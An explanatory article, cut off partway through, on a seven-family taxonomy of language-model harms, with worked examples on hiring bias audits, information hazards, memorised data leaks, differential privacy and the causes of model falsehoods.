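# Seven families of language-model harm: how they are defined, where they overlap and how they guide mitigation

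## Where do the seven families of language-model harm come from?

Large language models are computer systems that produce text, and some uses of them cause harm. A model may produce insults about an ethnic group, reveal a stranger's phone number, give bad legal advice or help a fraudster write to a victim. Researchers and companies often sort such harms into families, and one common grouping has seven: discrimination and hate speech, information hazards (harm from spreading true information), misinformation, misuse, human-computer interaction harms, socioeconomic harms, and intellectual property and legal harms. Researchers at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, published the first six in 2021 and revised them in 2022 and 2023 as part of a taxonomy, a set of named categories with rules for placing cases in them. Other researchers added the seventh.

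### What a language model does

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, software runs through a vast body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) so that the sequences in that text receive high probability. Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models*, write the probability of a passage as a product, with one factor for each token given the tokens before it:

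p(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The model outputs only these probabilities. To generate text, software randomly draws a token according to them, adds it to the passage, and repeats the process with the longer passage. Always choosing the most likely token tends to produce poor writing, so developers usually allow a little randomness.

Suppose a parent asks a language model how much fever medicine to give a six-year-old. The model might assign a probability of 0.8 to the right dose, 0.1 to the adult dose and the rest to other answers (these figures are invented). One reply in ten would contain the adult dose, in a sentence as fluent as the correct one. Basic training favours likely text, which is often true, but does not check whether it is true.

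A model that has had only this training continues whatever passage it is given. After a question it may well produce a second question, as text from a web forum might. Developers turn the model into an assistant by fine-tuning, which means training it further on chosen examples. They often add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and training raises the probability of the kind they prefer. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) counts the base model, the fine-tuning and any filters on input or output together as one "AI system", which is what most users interact with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research review backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes newer "reasoning systems", which use extra computing power to work through intermediate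 steps before the final answer. All of these additions shift the probabilities of different answers, often a long way, but the system still samples its answer from a distribution.

### Harm, hazard and risk

The parent's question illustrates the difference between hazard, harm and risk, terms that writers on the subject tend to use interchangeably. A hazard is a behaviour or property that could lead to harm, such as the model's tendency to output the adult dose. If the child becomes ill, the illness is the harm. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) defines harm as "an outcome negatively affecting people and their interests", so a wrong dose that the parent spots and ignores has harmed nobody. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, as it does in the EU AI Act's legal definitions, which are reproduced on the European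 Commission's *Article 3* page.

*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023), which proposes a standard way to document the risks of a particular application, points out that a hazard usually leads to harm only under further conditions. If one reply in ten gives too high a dose, and one parent in twenty acts on the reply without reading the label, one conversation in two hundred ends in an overdose. The mechanism is the whole causal route: the model assigns substantial probability to a false number, the number appears in a confident sentence, and the parent believes it and measures out that dose.

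A mitigation is any measure that makes the harm less likely or less severe. Developers can train the model to decline dosage questions or to cite a source for its numbers, which changes the one-in-ten figure. The company can put a warning beside the answer, which changes the one-in-twenty figure. A law can give the company a reason to do both by making it liable.

The DeepMind authors are looser with this vocabulary. Their headings include "hazards", "harms" and "uses", and they call nearly everything underneath a risk.

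### The report of 2021

The original report, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), describes 21 risks in six areas and states a mechanism for each area. All 23 authors worked at DeepMind, and a few also held university posts. DeepMind announced the report in *Language modelling at scale*, alongside a study of Gopher, its new 280-billion-parameter language model, so the company was cataloguing the dangers of a technology it was also building.

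Work began in autumn 2020 and ended in summer 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the 2022 version, Weidinger and colleagues first held "horizon-scanning" workshops and discussions, in which DeepMind researchers from several disciplines listed the problems that people had already seen in language models and tried to foresee others. The team then reviewed the literature to deepen the account of each risk and catch gaps, drawing on gender studies, philosophy, political science, technical work on safety and benchmarks, policy papers, civil society reports and news articles. Finally, they grouped the risks by common themes.

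This is a sensible way to get breadth, but it doesn't measure how often any harm occurs, and the workshops drew on the staff of a single company. The paper acknowledges the second limitation and states that the taxonomy would need more expertise and more perspectives, including those of affected communities.

Weidinger and colleagues wanted to support responsible decisions by organisations working on language models, contribute to public discussion of the risks and possible remedies, and guide research groups working on mitigation. The third aim is the most practical, and in their conclusion they write of breaking the risks into "smaller, actionable pieces". The idea is that a team can do more about a model that recites phone numbers than about "the dangers of AI". They also cautioned that the point at which a risk originates is only a partial guide to the best mitigation, and that mitigating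 one risk can make another worse.

The table lists the six areas, their mechanisms, the number of risks in each that the authors marked in 2021 as observed or anticipated, and the nearest equivalent among the 2023 names.

| Area in 2021 | Mechanism | Observed / anticipated | Nearest area in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, Exclusion and Toxicity | The model faithfully mirrors its training text, including what is unjust, toxic or oppressive in it | 4 / 0 | Representation & Toxicity Harms |
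| Information Hazards | The model outputs private or safety-critical facts that its training data contain or imply | 1 / 2 | Information & Safety Harms |
| Misinformation Harms | The model assigns high probability to statements that are false, misleading or of poor quality | 3 / 0 | Misinformation Harms |
| Malicious Uses | People deliberately use the model to cause harm | 0 / 4 | Malicious Use |
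| Human-Computer Interaction Harms | An application, such as a chatbot, engages the user in conversation | 1 / 2 | Human Autonomy & Integrity Harms |
| Automation, access, and environmental harms | Widely used applications built on the model benefit some groups much more than others | 2 / 2 | Socioeconomic & Environmental Harms |

Discrimination, information hazards and misinformation begin with the training text and what the model learns from it. Malicious use begins with a person's intention, interaction harm with the product's conversational form, and economic harm with how society adopts the product. One case can therefore belong to two families. The child's overdose counts as misinformation because the number was false and nobody meant to deceive. If the parent believed the number because the chatbot talked like a kindly doctor, it is also an interaction harm.

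Some of the risks fit their stated mechanism badly. Running a model uses electricity and causes carbon emissions whether or not its applications favour one group over another. The taxonomy lists weak performance in languages such as Javanese, which has more than 80 million speakers, under discrimination, where the stated mechanism is toxic text in the training data. But that weak performance comes from text missing from the training data. It seems best to read each mechanism as a description of the typical case in its area, because using it as a strict test of membership would exclude several of the taxonomy's own entries.

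### Observed and anticipated risks

The 2021 and 2022 papers label every risk as "observed" or "anticipated". In 2021, an observed risk was a well-documented problem that already needed a mitigation strategy, and an anticipated risk was one that needed more analysis to establish how likely it was. The 2022 definitions are more precise. An observed risk is one for which there is already evidence from language models, and an anticipated risk is one that nobody has yet seen in them but that seems likely enough to deserve attention. The 2021 list contains 11 observed risks and 10 anticipated ones.

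In the 2022 paper, "observed" can refer to a hazard, as defined above, as well as to actual harm. One observed risk is material harm from bad information in medicine or law. The main evidence for it is a test in which medical practitioners asked a chatbot based on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, whether a fictitious patient should commit suicide, and the chatbot said yes. Since no real patient was involved, the testers had observed a hazard. Other entries are based on events that affected real people. For instance, the South Korean company ScatterLab faced a class-action lawsuit after its chatbot Lee Luda disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data.

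Labelling a harm "observed" or "anticipated" involves a good deal of judgement, and some harms also changed label between 2021 and 2022, not always because of new evidence. Weidinger and colleagues labelled disinformation (false content produced to deceive) as anticipated in 2021 and observed in 2022, but most of the evidence they cited for it in 2022 was already in the earlier report. That evidence included the case of a college student whose GPT-3 blog post reached the top of the website Hacker News, with few readers suspecting that a machine had written it. Unequal access to the benefits of language models moved from observed to anticipated.

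By 2023, some of these questions had been answered. That year, Weidinger and colleagues described risks as "established" or "emerging" and labelled their examples as real or hypothetical. They could now give real examples of fraud, in which scammers imitate the voice of a trusted person, and of influence operations, which use fake news sites and channels to sway elections. Their example for cyberattacks and weapons development was still hypothetical.

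Two years later, Li and colleagues could start from incidents. They collected 499 publicly reported cases of harm involving generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) from two public databases, and coded each by the type of harm, its cause and who was affected. They took their first list of harms from DeepMind's taxonomy and one other, and ended with 41 harms in 12 categories. Malicious use was a prevalent cause, although in 2021 it had been the only area with no observed risks.

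Their figures should be interpreted with some care. When a report did not make clear whether anyone had suffered, the coders assumed the worst case, as they did for a chatbot user who had a dog put down on the chatbot's advice. Press attention also affects which cases reach a database. And because both databases define an incident as a single event, they seldom include slow harms, such as a gradual fall in the value of human artwork. Incident counts are therefore likely to understate the socioeconomic family in particular, so a list based on foresight is still of some use for that family.

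The division between existing harms and possible future ones has lasted. ASIS, an association of security professionals, quotes the 2026 edition of the international report as saying that general-purpose AI is "already causing real-world harm" and may pose further risks that "have not yet materialized".

### What the authors left out, and what they changed

The 2021 paper covered harms from the operation of language models. It excluded harms from the training stage, such as the working conditions of people who label data, the supply chains for hardware and, apart from brief references, the environmental impact of training. It also excluded risks specific to one application, such as a chatbot for psychotherapy, but it included conversational agents in general. It left out dangers that would require capabilities several years away, including superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability),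 as well as models that combine text with images or robotics. It did not assess the benefits of language models.

Some of these exclusions are out of date, because models now do much of what was considered "several years away" in summer 2021. The authors called their work a snapshot that would need updating.

The 2022 version is a shorter conference paper with the same six areas. It renamed the first "Discrimination, Hate speech and Exclusion" and the last "Environmental and Socioeconomic harms", and added lists of technical mitigations and of evidence for each area. It also improved the weakest mechanism, the one for interaction harms. The 2021 entry had named only a setting, conversation, and the 2022 entry added a cause, that people are deceived or made vulnerable by dealing directly with a powerful conversational agent. Some risks merged and one split, so the paper still announces 21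 risks although its headings add up to 20. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a large database of published AI risks, used the 2022 version as the first draft of its own categories, partly because that paper and its companions were among the most cited in the field.

Weidinger and colleagues wrote the 2023 version for a different purpose, to map which risks had safety tests and which had none. This required one list covering images, audio and video as well as text, so they merged their own scheme with several others and renamed most of the areas. They added exploitative data labour, which they had excluded in 2021, with the example of workers exposed to toxic recordings and images. They also expanded the old interaction area into one about human autonomy and integrity, which now included fake images or audio of a person made without consent.

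None of the three versions of DeepMind's taxonomy has an area for intellectual property or legal harm, but related cases appear under three other areas. The 2021 version notes under information hazards that models can memorise copyrighted text as well as private data. Under economic harms, it discusses output that imitates an artist closely enough to replace the work without infringing copyright. It treats word-for-word copying as a separate concern, still under legal debate, and gives it no entry of its own. The 2023 version lists training an image model on an artist's work without permission under autonomy and integrity, as "misappropriation and exploitation". Later writers on legal risk gathered such cases into a seventh family.

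## What counts as discrimination and hate speech?

The first of DeepMind's families covers harm that people suffer as members of a social group. This harm can come from what a model writes about them, how badly it works for them, or a decision someone bases on its output. In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues divided the family into four risks.

Social stereotypes and unfair discrimination arise when a model associates a group with a trait, such as Muslims with violence, or when people are treated unequally as a result. Hate speech and offensive language include slurs, threats, insults, profanity and incitement to violence. Exclusionary norms are assumptions in ordinary language that leave some people out. For instance, a model that defines a family as a man and a woman who marry and have children leaves out single parents. A model can also perform worse for some languages and social groups.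 In an invented example from Weidinger and colleagues, a chatbot explains in English that dolphins are mammals but replies to the same question in Czech that it doesn't know.

A model can perform poorly on language used by a group or on language about it. It may handle Swahili badly, or write fluent English but answer questions about Kurdish history much less accurately than questions about American history. Exclusion is a different problem from error. Software that must assign "he" or "she" to every person cannot refer correctly to someone who uses "they", however accurate it is for everyone else.

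### Allocational and representational harm

Weidinger and colleagues follow Barocas and Wallach in distinguishing allocational harm from representational harm. Allocational harm is the unfair distribution of resources or opportunities, such as jobs or loans, between social groups. Representational harm is stereotyping, demeaning or erasing a group, and it can occur even when nobody loses anything tangible.

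One learned association can cause both allocational and representational harm. A tool Amazon built to rank CVs marked applicants down for the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". If a company relied on such rankings, women would lose interviews, which is allocational harm. If a similar association led a chatbot to write stories in which women are never in charge, that would be representational harm. Assistants that present themselves as women can also do representational harm, but the taxonomy lists them under a different family, human-computer interaction.

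Weidinger and colleagues call stereotyping "pointwise" when it is visible in a single output. In early tests, GPT-3 matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of analogies, and each of those was recognizable as a stereotype on its own. "Distributional" stereotyping is visible only across many outputs, as when a model that writes fantasy stories makes every villain male. A filter that inspects one story at a time would miss this pattern. If the model chose evenly between men and women, three male villains in a row would occur one time in eight, so three stories would be weak evidence of bias. Twenty in a row would occur by chance about once in a million.

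### How skewed text becomes a decision

Training text is skewed partly because much of it records societies in which groups were unequal, and partly because some groups contribute far more of it than others. Developers can worsen the skew when they clean the data. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), African American English makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets, and filters remove it disproportionately.

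Training then turns frequencies into probabilities. Suppose 70% of the training sentences about a nurse use "she". A model that has learned this text well will give "she" a probability of about 0.7, and about seven in ten nurses in its stories will be women. If the software always picks the most likely word, all of them will be women. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that picking words this way may help explain why models promote exclusionary norms.

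Further training can weaken such associations, but it can also introduce new ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback often relies on a reward model, which predicts which answer people would prefer. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate for African American English than for the mainstream English of white Americans. They also often gave the African American English version of a text the lower score.

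The last step is a decision, such as whether to interview a job candidate. Suppose an employer's software puts that question to a model and acts on the more likely answer. If changing the candidate's name lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.51 to 0.49, the candidate loses the interview, but the same drop wouldn't change the outcome for a candidate at 0.9. A weak association therefore mostly harms borderline candidates, and an auditor needs many applications to detect it.

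### Hiring audits

A bias audit compares a tool's results for different groups. Suppose a screening tool receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, and selects 300 people from group A and 200 from group B. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, and the auditor divides the lower by the higher:

selection ratio = 20% / 30% ≈ 0.67

US employment practice has long used a ratio of 0.8 as a rule of thumb, known as the "four-fifths rule". According to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a ratio below 0.8 counts as initial evidence of adverse impact, and the employer then has to show that the selection method is related to the job. This tool would need to select at least 240 people from group B to pass. Failing the test doesn't prove discrimination, since the two groups of applicants might differ in relevant experience.

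The four-fifths rule is losing its official standing. It comes from 1978 federal guidelines, which the US government's personnel office dropped from its own hiring regulations in July 2026. NT Lakis' *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations* traces that change to a Justice Department opinion that the guidelines conflict with Title VII, a federal law against job discrimination. According to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the rule. Employers can still be liable under Title VII for practices that harm one group more than others, even unintentionally. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023.

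Researchers can rule out differences in experience by inventing the applicants. Economists have long tested human recruiters this way. In a well-known experiment published in 2004, applications with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, which is again a selection ratio of 0.67. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the method to 14 language models. They built 24,024 pairs of candidates for about 6,000 real job postings, with the two candidates in each pair differing only in name. Each model was given one candidate at a time and had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

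The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, chose only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. That is a gap of 510 pairs out of 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender bias favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points.

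Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the bias in the text and then moved towards neutrality. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. They regard a preference in either direction as unfair. It is also hard to tell from the gaps alone whether a model would pass the four-fifths rule. A two-point gap gives a ratio of 0.96 if the rates are 50% and 48%, but 0.67 if they are 6% and 4%.

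By contrast, salary estimates were higher for men in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026). The study used 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimated a salary for every version twice, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions.

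Names, titles and pronouns accounted for only part of that gap. Keita and colleagues had also used adjectives such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female versions, because people often describe men and women that way. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the wording accounted for the rest. An employer who audits only interview decisions could miss a bias in pay.

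The applicants in both studies were fictitious, so the results show a hazard rather than a harm. Real applicants have brought a class action against Workday, whose screening software nearly all Fortune 500 companies use. Gao and colleagues report that a federal judge ruled in June 2026 that Workday must face claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling doesn't settle whether the claims are true.

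### Bias in models that pass explicit tests

Many models now give fair answers when asked directly about a group. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) began with standard bias tests, and GPT-4 did well on them. For example, it correctly identified 98% of the questions that did not contain enough information to answer.

Bai and colleagues adapted a psychological test of implicit bias. The model receives a shuffled list of words, half pleasant and half unpleasant, and has to write "black" or "white" beside each. The score adds the share of pleasant words paired with "white" to the share of unpleasant words paired with "black", and subtracts 1. Random pairing gives about 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. In one run, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black", for the maximum score of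 1. Across eight models, the researchers found stereotyped associations on 19 of 21 topics, including age and the link between gender and science.

The colour words are a weakness in the word-pairing test, because "black" and "white" have good and bad meanings that are unrelated to race. The models showed less bias when the test used African or Arab names, and none for Asian or Hispanic names. Bai and colleagues also tested the models on decisions. GPT-4 wrote profiles of a Black and a White candidate, then recommended one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. It was more likely to recommend the White candidate for the executive job. The bias was weaker in decisions than in word pairing, but it is harder to attribute to the other meanings of the colour words.

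Reasoning before answering reduces the effect in some models. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word test on 15 of the stereotypes. With reasoning on, the average score of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 0.59 to 0.18. The score for OpenAI fell from 0.41 to 0.13, but that comparison used two different models, so reasoning may not explain all of the drop. Scores for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 hardly changed.

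The way people write can also reveal their background, including their social class and schooling, and Weidinger and colleagues point out that anti-discrimination law typically protects neither. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard American English version with the same meaning. Three models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness.

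When the models rated each tweet separately, the standard versions scored better on almost every trait. Kondapally and colleagues measured the gap with Cohen's d, the average difference in score divided by the standard deviation of the differences. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. For articulateness, d was between 0.59 and 0.69 in all three models. When the models saw both versions side by side, most gaps grew, and DeepSeek-V3's average d rose by 52%. Employers often rank candidates against one another, so audits that present candidates one at a time, like Gao and colleagues', may understate a ranking tool's bias.

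### Recognising stereotypes and erasure

People disagree more about whether a reply in ordinary conversation demeans or erases a group than about which candidate a tool selected. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) of Microsoft studied this for harms to disabled people. They drew up 12 categories of harm together with people with disabilities, then put 175 prompts to each of three models, which gave 525 replies. Two of the four annotators, all with experience of disability, labelled each reply as harmful or safe.

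Kim and colleagues measured inter-rater agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The average kappa was 0.31. Agreement was highest for stereotyping and for advice that could cause physical injury. It was only 0.18 for erasure, which here means ignoring a disability where it matters, and 0.09 for pity and glorification.

Erasure is probably harder to recognise than a stereotype, which appears in the words of the reply, because noticing an omission requires a view about what the reply should have included. Kim and colleagues add that disabled people themselves disagree about the boundaries of erasure and pity. The evidence is thin, as only ten prompts dealt with erasure. Still, vague instructions seem an unlikely explanation for the weaker agreement on erasure, since the same instructions produced much better agreement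 on stereotyping.

Many of the harmful replies followed harmless questions, and about 14% of the replies to such questions were harmful. For instance, a Deaf user who asked about careers received a list of jobs that Deaf people can do.

### Three kinds of mitigation

Data curation, which means choosing and documenting training text, is the most direct remedy for poor performance in a language, because the usual cause is missing text. Some languages, such as Seychellois Creole, have little digitised writing to collect. Developers also need to know which stereotypes to look for, and a team outside India may not recognise those of the caste system. Amazon's developers stopped its CV tool from penalising words that referred to women, but the tool still favoured men because Amazon's past hiring had done so. They had too few records of successful female applicants to retrain it, and the company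 abandoned the project.

Targeted fine-tuning suits exclusionary norms, where developers can write a better answer for the model to learn. In an example from Weidinger and colleagues, a model asked "What makes a person beautiful?" can learn to reply that beauty is subjective. Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning helps more broadly. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models produced completions that favoured the speaker's own group and disparaged others, but only some of the fine-tuned models did.

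Fine-tuning is less reliable against associations that the model never states openly. Kondapally and colleagues trained a Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the score it had given the standard one. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap between the two scores shrank for half of the 12 traits. When it compared them side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. Sun, Mao and colleagues found in *Aligned but Blind* that training a model to follow human values can increase implicit racial bias. In ambiguous contexts, the trained models represented race less in their early internal processing, which probably kept their safeguards from being triggered.

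A hate-speech classifier is a separate program that gives each piece of text a score, say from 0 to 1, for how likely the text is to be hateful. The developer chooses a threshold, and the system blocks everything that scores above it. Suppose a model produces 1,000 replies, of which 50 are hateful. The figures below are invented, but the trade-off they show is typical.

| Threshold | Hateful replies blocked (of 50) | Harmless replies blocked (of 950) | Hateful share of all blocked replies |
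|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 0.9 | 25 | 5 | 83% |

The developer of a children's app might accept the 95 wrongly blocked replies, but the developer of a service for history students probably shouldn't, because the service has to be able to discuss the Holocaust. Wrongful blocking also affects some speakers more than others, since classifiers flag harmless African American English more often than other English.

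Changing the threshold only helps if the classifier gives harmful text higher scores than harmless text. Kim and colleagues ran two existing classifiers on their replies, and these flagged 1% and 2% of the harmful ones, all in the stereotyping category. Image detectors also miss harmful content. In *Harm is not Universal*, Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) worked with disability experts to write guidelines on how images should portray people who are blind or have dwarfism. Among the images that standard detectors had passed as safe, 32% of those showing people who are blind and 38% of those showing people with dwarfism broke the guidelines.

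None of these remedies works for all four risks. A hate-speech classifier would not catch a hiring tool's "no" or a polite but wrong reply in Javanese. Training on more Javanese text would improve the answers in Javanese, but it could also introduce slurs people post in that language. Training a chatbot to describe families more inclusively is unlikely to change how it ranks CVs. An employer that uses a hiring tool needs to audit the tool's decisions and stop using it if it cannot correct them.

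## How do information hazards differ from misinformation?

Information hazards harm people through true information, while misinformation harms them through false or misleading information. Suppose a violent man asks a chatbot where his former wife lives. Her real address would let him find her, while a wrong one could send him to a stranger's house. A more accurate model would protect the stranger but put the woman in greater danger, so the two families can need opposite remedies even for the same question.

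### Bostrom's definition and the narrower one

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He left out false information because many of the ways it harms people are obvious, as when someone believes a cancer-causing drug is safe.

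Bostrom's catalogue of information hazards is broad. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a "data hazard", and even the idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission is an "idea hazard". The catalogue also covers film spoilers and the harm to a job applicant who loses to a better-informed rival. Whether something is a hazard can depend on whose interests are at stake. If the police learn where a criminal is hiding, that is a hazard for the criminal but good for nearly everyone else. Bostrom did not try to estimate how common these harms are or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge.

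Weidinger and colleagues quoted this definition in 2021, but their own category is much narrower. It covers models that leak or infer information that is private (a stranger's phone number), secret (a military plan) or safety-critical (an unrepaired flaw in widely used software). It does not cover the ending of a novel. Harm can follow even if the developer meant well and the user made no mistake. For instance, a chatbot that bluntly states a serious diagnosis may cause much more distress than a doctor, who would normally offer support along with it. The 2021 report also includes a truthful answer to someone who asks for the most reliable way to commit suicide.

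Some of the information that models leak is already public. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, reproduced phone numbers that people had published online. Bostrom's idea of an "attention hazard" helps explain why leaking public information can still be harmful. Someone who wants to do harm has to search for the means, and anything that shortens the search increases the risk. A chatbot can quickly supply a phone number that would be hard to find in an old web forum.

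Revealing a secret can also protect people, as Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge. If a model worked out from public documents that a carmaker was hiding a brake defect, the company would suffer but drivers would be safer. So the narrower definition still requires judging which secrets deserve protection.

### When a sensitive inference is false

Suppose an employer runs job applicants' social media posts through a model to find people with a history of depression, and rejects everyone the model flags. In this invented example, 100 of the 2,000 applicants have such a history, and the model flags 80 of them along with 190 of the other 1,900. By Bostrom's definition, the 80 were harmed by an information hazard, because what the employer learned about them was true, while the 190 were harmed by misinformation. Yet the employer treated all 270 the same way, and all the rejections are also discrimination.

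In their 2022 paper, Weidinger and colleagues discuss both groups under information hazards. They point out that a false inference about someone's sexual orientation can still lead to discrimination if other people believe it or act on it. Including false inferences departs from the definition, but for a good practical reason. The usual remedy for misinformation is greater accuracy, and a perfectly accurate model would spare the 190 but expose all 100 applicants who have had depression. To protect everyone, the developer has to stop the model from making such inferences, or the law has to stop employers from using them.

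Strictly, then, the false inference is misinformation, but the remedy comes from the other family. It seems best to record the case under both.

### Leaks of memorised data

A model can leak private information that it memorised from its training data. If a web page gives a woman's name followed by her ten-digit phone number, training can make that number the most likely continuation of her name. There are ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, so a model that outputs the right one has almost certainly memorised it. Weidinger and colleagues compare such a model to a "storage device".

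The 2021 report cites an experiment in which researchers sampled text from GPT-2 and estimated that at least 0.1% of the samples were word-for-word copies from the training data. Some of the copies contained personal information, and nobody had to trick the model into producing them. At that rate, a service that generated a million replies a day would copy its training data about a thousand times, though most of the copies might be harmless. Copilot, a programming assistant based on GPT-3, leaked working API keys, codes that give one program access to another.

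Models are also useful partly because they memorise. T5, a Google model, scored 44.7 on a test of factual questions, but 22.0 after researchers removed every question it could have answered by copying from its training data. The same process can therefore store the capital of France, a private address or whole passages of a copyrighted book, which raises separate legal questions.

These measurements show that leaks happen, but they are several years old and come from models much smaller than today's, so they don't show how often current chatbots leak. According to the report, memorisation increases with model size. Developers can also leak data in other ways. ScatterLab, the company behind the chatbot Lee Luda, uploaded a version of its model with personal information to the code-sharing site GitHub, and was later fined for harvesting user data without consent.

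### Inference of private traits

A model can also reveal something about a person who appears nowhere in its training data by combining what the person writes with patterns in text about other people.

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users have a certain illness, and three harmless remarks are each five times as common among people with the illness as among everyone else. One might concern sleep, another a change of diet and the third a cancelled holiday. If the remarks are independent of one another, each multiplies the odds of illness by five:

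| Remarks the user has made | Odds of illness | Probability of illness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 2% |
| One | 0.10 | 9% |
| Two | 0.51 | 34% |
| Three | 2.55 | 72% |

Together, the three remarks make the illness more likely than not, though no single remark reveals it. The factor of five comes entirely from what other people have written. Weidinger and colleagues call this a collective privacy problem, because one person loses privacy when others give up their data.

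The evidence for inference by language models was weaker than for leaks, and both the 2021 and 2022 versions labelled this risk as anticipated. Their evidence came from earlier software that used tweets to predict people's political orientation, age and relapses into addiction, with some success. Sometimes the list of accounts a person followed was enough. Weidinger and colleagues argued that a message to a chatbot could be as revealing as a tweet. Kondapally and colleagues' experiment with pairs of tweets gives this some support, because models rated the tweets differently depending on the dialect, but it didn't test whether the models could correctly identify anyone's background.

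It may be impossible to infer some traits reliably from language. Weidinger and colleagues regard attempts to infer sexual orientation from a portrait as inherently prone to error, and critics have compared such research to phrenology, the old practice of judging character from the shape of the skull. These inferences can harm people however inaccurate they are, as the example of the 190 applicants illustrates.

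### Data cleaning and differential privacy

Leaks and inferences have different causes, though they may feel the same to the person affected. If a developer removes a phone number from the training data, the model cannot memorise it. Software can find most phone numbers because they follow a few standard formats, but it is much more likely to miss a sentence such as "the man at number 37 is drinking again". People may also post private information about others without asking, or withdraw their consent after training has finished.

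Cleaning the training data does far less to stop a model from inferring private facts about someone, because the model learns the relevant patterns from other people's text. To remove the link between certain remarks and depression, a developer would have to delete much of what people have written about depression, which would make the model less able to help anyone who asked about it.

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee that doesn't depend on finding every sensitive passage. It limits how much one person's data can change the result of training. Let D be a training dataset, and let D′ be the same dataset without one person's records. M is the training procedure, which involves some randomness. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible trained models,

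Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

and the same is true with D and D′ exchanged. In practice, developers often use a slightly weaker version that adds a very small number, δ, to the right-hand side. They usually achieve the guarantee by limiting how far any one example can shift the model's parameters and adding random noise at each step, which has side effects of its own.

A larger ε (epsilon) means a weaker guarantee. Suppose that, without Alice's records, there is a one-in-a-million chance that training produces a model that outputs her phone number. Including her records can multiply that chance by at most e^ε. If ε is 1, the limit is about 2.7 in a million. If ε is 8, it is about 2,981 in a million, or 0.3%. The true chance may be much lower. If ε is 0, no one's records make any difference, so the model learns nothing from them.

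It is also hard to say what counts as one person's data on the web. A developer may apply the guarantee to single documents, but if Alice's number appears in ten of them, the multiplier becomes e^(10ε), or about 22,000 when ε is 1. Weidinger and colleagues reported in 2022 that researchers had fine-tuned only small models with differential privacy, and that it was not yet clear whether the method would suit training from scratch on large web text datasets.

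The formula also shows why differential privacy offers little protection against inference. If a model can infer Alice's depression from patterns in other people's writing, it can do so whether or not her own records are in the training data. The two probabilities are about the same, so the guarantee is satisfied even though her employer learns about her illness. Weidinger and colleagues suggest preventing models from making certain kinds of inference, which developers may have to do separately for each application. Neither cleaning the training data nor differential privacy helps when a chatbot finds an address on the web that the data never contained.

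### Why models state falsehoods

Weidinger and colleagues begin their explanation of misinformation by noting that a likely sentence isn't necessarily true. Training text contains novels, jokes, outdated facts and deliberate disinformation, a harm that belongs under misuse. A model that mirrors this text will give some probability to similar statements.

Removing every falsehood from the training text would not stop a model from producing false statements. A model trained on "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may give a fair probability to "Leila owns a cat", even if she doesn't. "Birds can fly" and "birds cannot fly" are almost identical as strings of words, and some early models failed to tell such pairs apart. Some statements, such as "Obama is president", are true only at certain times. Models also tend to favour common words over rare ones, so GPT-3 often gave answers like "America"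 when the correct answer was an obscure place such as Keetmanshoop in Namibia.

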